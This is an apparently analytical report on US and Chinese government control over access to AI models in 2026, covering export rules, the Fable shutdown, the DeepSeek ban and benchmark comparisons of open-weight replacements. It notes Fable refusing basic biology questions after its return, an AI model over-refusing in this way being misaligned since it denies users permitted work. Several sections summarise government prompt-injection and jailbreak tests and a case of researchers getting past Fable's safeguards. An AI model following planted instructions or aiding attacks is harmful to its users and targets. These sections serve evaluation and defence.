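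The sale of TikTok that Trump ordered in 2020 didn't go through, and Beijing never had to announce a refusal. Beijing still had a say when Trump tried again to settle the app's ownership in 2025. In April of that year, he said that China had backed away from a nearly finished deal because of new American tariffs. Under the arrangement that took effect in January 2026, the new American company uses ByteDance's algorithm under licence. Beijing could by then use a rule about technology exports to bargain for concessions on other subjects.

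An ordinary licensing requirement for closed AI models would give Beijing similar leverage. If Microsoft wanted to host a future Kimi model whose weights weren't public, officials could delay the application during a dispute over chips or tariffs without saying the two were connected. Microsoft would not know whether the delay was procedural or depended on a trade agreement.

Open releases make it harder for Beijing to limit access. TikTok's algorithm was secret and had one owner and a few possible buyers, so Beijing could hold up a single transaction. Published weights are available to everyone at once. To deny them to American companies, officials would have to stop the release before publication for the whole world, including the developing countries that Beijing wants to win over.

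In 2020 the revised catalogue also took effect immediately, in the middle of a negotiation. The AI entries, by contrast, have had a month of public comment, and companies know the proposed thresholds in advance. As in 2020, the registration duty covers exports already in progress, so a deal that was close to signing on 16 October also had to be registered.

### Why Beijing wants control

The ministry gives safety as its main reason for the AI entries. The spokesperson said hostile groups could use some of the listed technologies to attack critical infrastructure, defence systems or government networks. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, against Chinese interests. That worry explains why Beijing would want strong models of its own and perhaps why it would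 want to keep them from others.

A second reason is to stop Chinese companies from moving their technology abroad and selling it. In summer 2025 Manus, a start-up that had built a popular AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. In December Meta agreed to buy it for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion, 荣 writes. Within two weeks Chinese authorities began an investigation. In April 2026 they ordered the companies to undo the deal, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again.

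荣 argues that this case did much to shape the new export rules. The registration duty supports that view because one of its triggers is a technology's owner coming under foreign control, as Manus did. A rule designed with Manus in mind would make it harder for Meta to buy a Chinese AI company but wouldn't affect an American start-up that downloads DeepSeek's weights.

Officials also want bargaining power. The spokesperson said the revision was routine and not aimed at any country. Yuyuan Tantian was more candid, writing that the system would let regulators find and stop risky technology transfers within complex business networks and would give China more say over international rules. Rong likewise describes the control list as a bargaining chip in negotiations on AI governance. This motive conflicts with open releases more directly than the other two do, because China would have little to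 bargain with if it had already given away everything valuable.

Some Chinese scholars want to go further. Huang Li, whose research has state funding, calls for a list of models that developers may not open-source, Cheung and Wang report. The list would include models whose weights could help someone work out how to make parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The category for finding vulnerabilities could become very large, since the skills that make a model good at fixing code also help it find them.

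### Why Beijing also wants open models

China's shortage of computing power is a strong reason to keep publishing weights, because doing so lets developers around the world improve Chinese models on their own machines. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States, according to an account that Cheung and Wang cite. They also put 2025 AI spending at $350 billion or more for America's four biggest technology firms and under $40 billion for the Chinese equivalents combined.

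Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers, which can adapt their chips directly to a model. Chinese government offices, banks and the military benefit too, because they can run an open model offline and train it on classified data without relying on a supplier that could cut them off. None of this requires releasing the weights abroad, but in practice a developer could hardly keep them inside the country after giving them to thousands of Chinese organisations.

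Foreign policy also gives Beijing a reason to keep access open. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which promises developing countries help with AI. The spokesperson said that technology exports among its members would get extra support. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor quoted by Cheung and Wang, argues that countries that adopt Chinese open models will naturally accept the technical standards and rules that come with them. Blocking the best models would make that difficult to achieve.

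Commercial considerations also affect whether Chinese companies release their models' weights. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said in 2025 that a Chinese company had to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API". Traffic on OpenRouter and Vercel suggests that many customers have since become less reluctant. If American companies are now willing to send data directly to DeepSeek, Chinese developers have less reason to release their weights, regardless of what the export rules allow.

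In a July speech at Shanghai's World AI Conference, President Xi Jinping promoted open source but also spoke at length about AI risks and called for new laws and monitoring (Trivium China, 2026). Trivium expected this to lead to a stronger emphasis on safety, possibly with tighter control over how developers release and distribute model weights.

For now, the two sides are easy to reconcile. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little for China's security, because most people lack the computing power to run them at a dangerous scale and the United States, the one country with enough, already has stronger models. This argument would no longer hold if Chinese developers overtook the American ones, or put dangerous abilities into models small enough to run cheaply. Beijing would then have much more reason to refuse a licence for the weights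 that American companies most wanted.

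## What happened when governments did cut access

By early December 2026, no Chinese government order had cut off American companies' access to an AI model, but the US government had cut off access to two American models. In June, Commerce Department restrictions led Anthropic to shut down its newest models for more than two weeks. A separate order required federal civilian agencies to stop using DeepSeek, but private companies could still use Chinese models.

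### The June order on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was for selected organisations. On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

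*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive took effect immediately and that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore shut off both models for everyone that day, so American companies also lost access to Fable, although the order was about foreigners. Anthropic's other models kept working.

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports and involves no public comment period. The department treated remote use of a model through an API as an export, although it had long told companies in published opinions that remote access to cloud software was not one. The law firm Mayer Brown calls this reasoning novel in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the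 department had exceeded its powers. Anthropic obeyed the order in the meantime, so doubts about its legality gave customers no extra time.

The government worried that someone could get around Fable's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used the model to get information about carrying out a cyberattack, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic said the weaknesses it had seen demonstrated were minor and that other public models could find them too.

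Access returned in stages. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that in late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable was back on Anthropic's services the next day and on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds soon after.

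The restored service had new safeguards that passed some cybersecurity questions and routine coding tasks to the older Opus 4.8, and some users complained that Fable now refused basic biology questions. A company that had tested Fable in June would have needed to test it again in July.

### Where Fable's users went

The most detailed public record of what customers did comes from OpenRouter. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blogger's study of the router's daily figures, gives each developer's share of the input tokens that users sent:

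| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |

Fable was available for the first few days of the second week and not at all in the last two weeks. The study concludes that Z.ai's new GLM-5.2 took most of the share that Anthropic lost. But the five Chinese developers' combined share fell from 67.6% in the week of Fable's release to 65.8% two weeks later, so GLM-5.2 seems to have gained mainly at the expense of other Chinese models. Anthropic's traffic rose from about 4.6 trillion tokens in the week before Fable came out to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June, but its share fell because the rest of the platform grew faster.

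The daily figures also suggest that the launch of GLM-5.2 mattered more than the loss of Fable. In the three days after the shutdown, Z.ai's older GLM-5.1 handled less traffic than usual. Two of those days were a weekend, but traffic was also below average on Monday. Traffic to Z.ai's models jumped only on 16 June, when the company announced GLM-5.2.

Fable had been on sale for only three days, too short for most companies to build anything on it. Even a month after its launch, it accounted for 6% of Anthropic tokens and 11% of Anthropic spending in Ramp's data, according to the investor Tunguz. If OpenRouter's customers had used it at the same rate, it would have had about 1% of the platform's tokens, far less than GLM-5.2 gained.

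The study puts GLM's share at 0% in early June, although its own daily figures for GLM-5.1 work out at nearly 2%. The listed developers' shares also add up to almost 100% in the first two weeks, leaving no room for Moonshot or Alibaba, so the shares probably cover only the most heavily used models. Like most OpenRouter figures, these are worldwide.

Some customers probably tried Chinese models because Fable was no longer available. Kilo, which sells a coding tool that works with hundreds of models, responded to the shutdown by recommending two American models, GPT-5.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and two Chinese ones, MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.7 Code. Kilo's *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos* reports that M3 had been the third most popular model among Kilo's users on OpenRouter since the news broke. But M3 was new that month and cost about a fortieth as much as Fable, which could explain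 its popularity just as well.

There is no sign of a lasting move away from Anthropic. The share of businesses paying the company rose slightly between June and July in Ramp's records. Most customers who lost Fable still had Opus 4.8 on the same account, and many probably went back to it.

### The order against DeepSeek

On 20 October the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order requiring federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove the ones they had. DeepSeek is the only AI developer the order names, according to Johnson (2026) in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, so the order does not stop agencies from using Kimi or Qwen. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) describes the order more broadly, as covering AI from "Chinese companies".

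DHS signed the order months before publishing it. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives the text's original release date as 24 July, and TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* also puts the order in late July, but Johnson dates the secretary's letter to 26 June.

Agencies had to remove DeepSeek immediately or request an exception within 60 days, with a compelling reason such as the effect on a critical part of their work. The notice doesn't specify whether the 60 days ran from 24 July or from publication. The deadline would be 22 September in the first case, four weeks before the public could read the order, and 19 December in the second.

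The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", which very probably includes DeepSeek weights that an American host runs for an agency. Most of the risks that DHS lists, such as servers in China and the collection of personal data, would not arise in that case, but DHS also says that the models themselves may contain malware. The phrase "developed using" might even cover software that programmers wrote with a DeepSeek assistant. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, says that tracking such products will be a major challenge and that the order does not cover private computers or personal use.

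A ban affects contractors that sell to the agencies it covers. DHS acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The first public order under that act, in September 2025, applied to a different set of agencies. It barred contractors with new or modified contracts from supplying those agencies with products from the software company Acronis, according to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts. The standard contract clause also restricts contractors' own "use" of a banned product, but National Law Review wrote after the Acronis order that the meaning of "use" was unsettled.

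A firm that sells the Labor Department a chatbot built on DeepSeek would therefore have to replace the model. It is less clear whether its programmers could use DeepSeek while working on the government contract. The firm could keep DeepSeek for its other customers, but maintaining two versions of a product costs money, and some firms will find it simpler to drop the model altogether. So an order to federal agencies can reduce private use without banning it.

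A second federal rule also applies to other Chinese developers. On 19 October the General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing for much of the government, introduced a contract clause for AI systems that handle government data. Thompson Hine's *Government Increases Compliance Obligations for Contractors Providing or Using AI* describes a draft that allowed contractors to use only "American AI systems". The final clause still has requirements on origin and foreign control, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). But it doesn't apply to contractors that use language models only on their internal systems.

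American developers can lose government business in much the same way. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to provide a version of its model without safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal appeals court later backed the Pentagon, based on a broad reading of the same 2018 act, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

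### Proposals to restrict private use

The Trump administration has also considered measures that would affect private companies. On 20 July Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* described four, all of which officials who wanted to protect innovation had stopped:

| Measure considered | Likely effect on American users | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Putting Chinese AI developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist | Dealing directly with the developer would be legally risky | A government panel had approved DeepSeek's listing, but the administration held off |
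| A security advisory about Chinese developers | No legal duty, but a strong reason for company lawyers to object | Agencies issued an advisory in September, about copying |
| An executive order on hosting | Only companies that guaranteed security and accepted liability could host Chinese models | No order followed |
| Supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open-source models | Possibly a direct restriction on using them | No rules followed |

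A ban gained support again in July because Kimi K3 had just shown how strong Chinese models had become. Some officials who had resisted restrictions, including White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had also left by then.

The Entity List is the closest to being ready for use. An interagency panel approved the listing of DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms in 2025, but the administration held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to a Reuters report cited in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

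A source told Axios that listing the developers would effectively cut off access for American companies without a licence. That may overstate the effect, because the list restricts what American suppliers can sell or send to a listed firm, not what they can receive from it. A company might need a licence to send technical data to DeepSeek's API. It probably would not need one to run weights it had already downloaded, though a cautious legal department might forbid that anyway.

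Washington had not banned private use of Chinese models by early December. In its newest measure, on 16 November, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American chips, partly by requiring overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify the end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The rule took effect immediately. American companies can still use every Chinese model they already have, but future models may arrive later because Chinese developers train some of their models on chips abroad.

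### The accusation that Moonshot copied Fable

The Trump administration accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable's answers, which gave supporters of restrictions a new argument. On 27 July China's commerce ministry rejected such American accusations and threatened countermeasures.

The dates limit how much Moonshot could have copied from Fable. Fable was available from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July and published the weights later. Unless it had other access, Moonshot had less than three weeks to collect Fable's answers. That might be long enough for the last stage of training, which improves a nearly finished model's reasoning or coding. It is far too short to train such a large model from the start, so Moonshot must have done most of the training earlier.

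On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI widened the accusation in a joint advisory. They said that DeepSeek and five other Chinese AI companies had been extracting answers from American models since at least late 2024. They also said that the companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges and that the Chinese government probably knew. This is more plausible than the claim that one model's answers explain K3, because it describes a long campaign against several models.

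Washington considered sanctions against the accused developers in July. In October it sanctioned five Chinese entities over AI secrets stolen in a separate case, in which an engineer had taken files from Google. VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. Similar sanctions on Moonshot would make it harder for the company to raise money, but they would not by themselves stop an American business from running Kimi.

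### Arguments for and against a ban

Supporters of restrictions worry mainly about security, including hidden backdoors and weak defences against attackers. Tests by the American standards institute NIST give the second concern some support, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model that NIST tested were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow an attacker's malicious instructions. In a separate test using jailbreaking (tricks to get past safeguards), DeepSeek answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

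Using an American host can keep a company's data away from China, but this kind of weakness remains because it is in the model itself. The results apply only to the DeepSeek versions that NIST tested. They are a better argument for testing each model before using it than for banning every model from one country.

Companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell and Palantir backed an open letter of 24 July in favour of keeping downloadable models available. They argued that these models support research and competition and give users more control over their data. Nearly 200 start-ups also opposed broad restrictions, which they said would raise development costs and strengthen the big sellers of closed models. Many of these companies have a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells the chips on which companies run open models and publishes some of its own. But the start-ups' point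 about costs is hard to dispute, since price was the main reason many companies chose Chinese models.

David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. An anonymous source told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models.

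Anthropic did not sign the July letter, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 27 July that the company opposed a blanket ban. He wanted lower-risk open models to remain available and systems capable of serious harm to undergo stricter evaluation. He also called for tighter chip controls and action against large-scale copying of models' outputs. In June, Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe models if it followed a transparent and fair legal process.

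Controls based on capability are easier to justify on safety grounds than controls based on nationality. They would also most affect the strongest open models, such as Kimi K3, which compete most directly with Anthropic's models. The cheap models that handle most of the traffic to Chinese models on OpenRouter would probably remain available.

### How Washington could enforce a ban

A ban on downloaded weights would be hard to enforce technically, because a company can run its copy on offline machines. After enough further training, it may also be hard to prove which model the company started from. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* says that individuals could still reach DeepSeek's website through a virtual private network (VPN), although limits on apps and payments would have some effect.

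Most businesses would obey a ban whether or not officials could inspect their machines. A public company is unlikely to risk penalties, and questions from its auditors, to save money on tokens. Officials could also focus on the American companies that host the models, which are fairly few and have contracts, bank accounts and known addresses. If Fireworks AI and its main competitors stopped serving Kimi, most companies without large servers of their own would lose access to it, even if the weights stayed online.

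The US government may not need a formal ban to curb the use of Chinese models. One of Axios' sources described a "slower and more durable" approach that combined purchasing rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure on companies that use the models. The DeepSeek order, the September advisory and the congressional letters to Airbnb, Cursor's maker and DoorDash fit that description.

### Whether Washington or Beijing is the nearer risk

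For companies that use a Chinese model through an American host or on their own machines, the US government is clearly a more immediate risk than the Chinese government. It can order a host to stop serving weights that are already in the United States, which the Chinese government cannot do. The June directive also shows that the US government will cut off a commercial model within hours, whereas China published its licence rules as a draft first.

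Beijing could close the developers' own services to Americans by an order to the developers, and Washington could do so by an order to their customers. Beijing is the greater threat to Americans' access to future models because it could stop a developer from publishing the weights, while Washington can only slow the developers down by limiting their supply of chips.

A ban on Chinese models could also last much longer than the Fable shutdown. Anthropic regained access for its customers by negotiating, adding safeguards and promising to let the government test future models before their release. Moonshot would find it harder to make such an agreement with Washington, particularly if Beijing objected. American users would also have fewer easy alternatives. Fable's customers could switch to Opus on the same account, but a ban on all Chinese developers would remove Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek together.

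Moving to American models doesn't remove the risk of a cut-off. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. After the June directive, the lawyer Hengesbaugh advised companies in *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models* to plan for losing a model and, where feasible, to build their systems around several. Hengesbaugh admitted that this could be costly and inefficient. Using several models gives the best protection when they come from different countries as well as different developers.

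The strongest reason to expect no ban on private use soon is that the administration doesn't want to upset relations with Beijing. When it issued the November chip rule, the two countries were observing a fragile trade truce, and President Trump was leaving for Asia, where he expected to meet President Xi for the third time in a year. If the truce failed, Washington would have less reason to hold back. Beijing promised "all necessary measures" to protect its companies after the DeepSeek order, and it might respond to a ban with limits of its own. American companies could then face cut-offs from both governments within a short time.

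## What tests show about the replacements

If Chinese developers stopped supplying new models, an American company could keep running the Chinese weights it or its host already had. It could also switch to an open-weight model from the United States or another country, or to a cheap closed model. In early December 2026, the strongest American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo. On a broad index of tests, it was about three months behind the strongest Chinese one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

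### Capability lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated each model's capability lag, the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. The scores come from the Progress Index of the research firm Artificial Analysis. The firm's better-known Intelligence Index is less suitable for comparing models over time because its tests change between versions.

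| Model | Score | First closed model to reach it | Lag when the weights came out | Lag on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days | 177 days |

The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Moonshot took 64 days to catch up with Fable 5.1. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts it at 93 days by wrongly including the 29 days after the weights came out on 4 November.

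On 3 December the two lags differed by 84 days. If a company that always wants the strongest open-weight model had to replace Kimi with Ergo, it would drop from the level closed models reached in September to the level they reached in June. That gap would stay at about three months, rather than grow, if American and Chinese developers both kept up their pace.

This estimate is rough. The best closed score rises in jumps, so a few points more or less could change a model's lag by months. The 84 days are the time between Anthropic's releases of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Comparing the lags at release gives 111 days, or 80 with the older Kimi K3, which was 95 days behind at release. In points, Ergo is much closer to Kimi than Kimi is to Fable 5.2.

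Fable 5 was also hard to test. *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender* reports that the model refused some test prompts and passed others to the weaker Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 had answered every prompt itself, it might have reached Kimi's score too, and both lags would then start in June. But customers could buy only the version that refused or passed on some prompts, so its score is more useful to them.

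The estimate applies only to the most capable open-weight models. Ergo is probably more capable than it needs to be for the simple jobs that companies give to "Flash" models, so those companies would care more about its price than its capability.

### Ergo and other American open-weight models

Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, with 55 billion active for each token, and works only with text, according to TrustList's *Ergo*. Its smallest download is 626 gigabytes, so, unlike Kimi K3, it fits on a common server with eight H200 chips.

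Amazon's licence lets companies run, change and redistribute Ergo for free. But The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that a hosting provider needs a separate agreement with Amazon if its group's gross revenue exceeds $20 million in any twelve consecutive months. Large hosts probably pass that threshold, so customers without their own servers may have fewer hosts to choose from than they do for DeepSeek.

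Amazon (2026) published results for Ergo and twelve other models on twelve tests. The table gives four of the tests, with most scores from Amazon's own runs:

| Model | Developer | AI SWE | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GDPval-AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 58.6 | 77.9 | 63.3 | 89.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | 44.3 | 69.5 | 36.9 | 87.4 |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | 65.4 | 74.2 | 46.2 | 86.2 |
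| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab, US | 51.3 | 67.3 | 12.9 | 88.4 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta, US | 28.1 | 56.6 | 5.1 | 86.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia, US | 4.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 78.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 39.4 | 59.1 | 30.1 | 86.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Anthropic, US | 85.3 | 71.3 | 65.2 | 90.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | OpenAI, US | 80.8 | 71.2 | 58.3 | 87.5 |

AI SWE is a private test of software tasks from Amazon's own businesses. DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench are public coding tests. In Terminal-Bench, the model carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The score for all three is the percentage of tasks the model solves on its first attempt. GDPval-AA covers professional work, such as preparing documents.

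On AI SWE, Ergo solved 65% of the tasks. Opus 5.5 solved 85% but cost about ten times as much. Ergo failed more than twice as often, and The Rundown AI advises companies to count retries and human review before concluding that it is cheaper.

Ergo beat Kimi on all three of Amazon's private tests, but Kimi led on eight of the nine public ones. The exception was FrontierSWE v2, where Ergo scored 31.5 and Kimi 29.3. Kimi's largest lead on a coding test was 17 points, on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

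Amazon regards its private tests as more objective than public ones because it keeps the test data out of training. Still, Ergo's developers work at Amazon and may have trained it for the kind of work Amazon does. Public tests could be biased in the opposite direction, since any developer can prepare for them. A company whose work resembles neither set of tests can't tell from these results which model would suit it better.

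Inkling 2 Small is the next best American choice on AI SWE, ahead of GLM-5.3. But the Inkling family may rely partly on Chinese models or material, as Hugging Face reported of the original Inkling, so a cut-off might slow its development too.

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored close to zero on the coding tests. Poor compatibility with Amazon's test software may partly explain this, particularly as Harvey got useful results from training a Nemotron model. Nemotron's main advantage is openness. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Nvidia releases much of the training data as well as the weights. Nvidia's licence for the small Nemotron 3 Nano grants perpetual, royalty-free rights, according to Liora.

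The newest OpenAI model in Lambert's October timeline of important open-weight models is gpt-oss, from August 2025. The larger version has about 120 billion parameters, less than a twentieth as many as Kimi K3, and both versions have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Google designs its open-weight Gemma models mainly for phones, laptops and single servers. These OpenAI and Google models may be good enough to sort emails or summarise documents, but they don't narrow the gap between the best American and Chinese open-weight models, because Ergo leads all American open-weight models on the Progress Index.

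### Mistral and low-priced closed models

Mistral, a Paris company, released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web. In Amazon's results, Large 4 trails Ergo on eleven of the twelve tests, often by a wide margin, and leads by half a point on the other, GDPval-AA. It is clearly worse than Kimi at coding.

Some companies may care more about Mistral's location than its scores, because neither a Chinese export order nor an American ban on Chinese models would apply to Large 4. A company that mainly drafts and checks documents could keep Large 4 as a fallback and lose little quality, if GDPval-AA is a fair guide to such work. It would have to check the licence first, because the licences for some of Mistral's earlier models restrict commercial use.

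Meta's low-priced Muse Ember scored 36 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in November, compared with 65 for Fable 5.2. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 11 to 12 points below the top closed models, which puts it at about 53. Ember is therefore no substitute for Kimi on difficult work, but it could take over some of the routine work that companies give to Flash models. Meta's downloadable Muse Spark Open is a separate model.

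A somewhat more expensive closed model can do much better than Kimi on some work. One test in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* has 60 software tasks that require judgement, such as choosing a design or noticing that correct code would still be a mistake to release. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6%, ahead of the larger Opus 5.5 at 45.6%. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max each scored 16.7%.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder each scored 16.1%, no better than the Chinese models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models scored far above everyone else's on this test. A company that chose a closed model only because it was American might gain nothing. Several of the models, including Sonnet and Kimi, ran at their maximum settings, which use more tokens than most companies would pay for in routine work.

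Another disadvantage of closed models as a fallback is that the developer can retire the version a company depends on, or an order like the one against Fable can make it unavailable overnight.

### Government tests of Chinese models

The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), puts Chinese models further behind than Raschka does. In April CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the best American models. But it was the strongest Chinese model the centre had assessed, and it did best in mathematics, software engineering and natural science, according to dig.watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

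CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it came out in June, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. CAISI combines the test results on a scale where a model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a task, so if the lower model has a 50% chance, the higher one has about a 91% chance.

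The gap depends heavily on the test:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (coding, private) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (coding, public) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions, public) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics, public) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

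SWE-Bench Verified, a public coding test, uses real bugs reported in well-known public software. PortBench, a private test, requires a model to rewrite a working program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 was about 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified and 36 points behind on PortBench. Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

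Calculations based on public scores show a shorter lag for Chinese models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* applies a method much like Raschka's to the Intelligence Index and finds a lag of 2.2 months for V4 Pro and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

Private tests probably explain much of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 tests and finds open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Questions and answers from a public test can end up in a model's training data, even by accident, and developers can train models on similar problems.

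CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, so some suspicion is reasonable. But it publishes its scores and methods, reports Chinese models' successes in mathematics, and reproduced two of Z.ai's own results. Its capability tests do favour the American models in one way, because CAISI turned off some of their safeguards, while ordinary customers use versions that refuse more requests.

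If Chinese models do better on public tests than on unfamiliar work, Kimi's real lead over Ergo may be less than three months. Amazon's private tests suggest the same. But American open-weight developers can also prepare for public tests, and CAISI's two reports predate Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Security results

NIST published DeepSeek's poor security results in September 2025, in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. GLM-5.2 did much better on a similar test of whether agents follow an attacker's instructions.

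In that test, CAISI placed malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that an agent had to read. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software that kept generating new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. A business that lets an agent read outside email should therefore limit what the agent can do without approval, whichever model it uses.

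Misuse is a separate problem. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software. CAISI reports that Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop such work in a joint assessment by British and American government testers. This matters mainly to companies that offer a model to the public, and they can add their own filters.

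In the same assessment, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall for cyberattack ability, compared with an average of 76.2% for top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that lag for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's separate cyber index. Defenders need many of the same skills to find weaknesses in their own software, which gives a security company a good reason to pay for a closed model, but not a shop that uses Kimi to answer customers.

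CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro and tested the models on its own cloud servers. It warns that results could differ on the developer's API or through a hosting provider. Comparable government tests of Ergo would help buyers, since being American doesn't guarantee that a model is secure.

### How a frozen model ages

After a cut-off, a company could stay with Kimi K3.1 Pro, or with GLM-5.3 if it wanted something smaller. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, according to *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026), and can fit on one eight-chip H200 server in compressed form. The *GLM-5.3* download page lists Z.ai's own licence instead of a standard one, so a company's lawyers would need to read it.

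From then on, the frozen model would fall a day further behind the best closed models every day. If Moonshot released nothing more, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about nine months behind them in early June 2027. If American open-weight models stayed about six months behind, one of them would match Kimi K3.1 Pro in late February 2027. By this estimate, a company that could keep its Kimi weights would have nearly three months to test replacements before a newer American open-weight model was as good. American developers could easily miss the February date, though.

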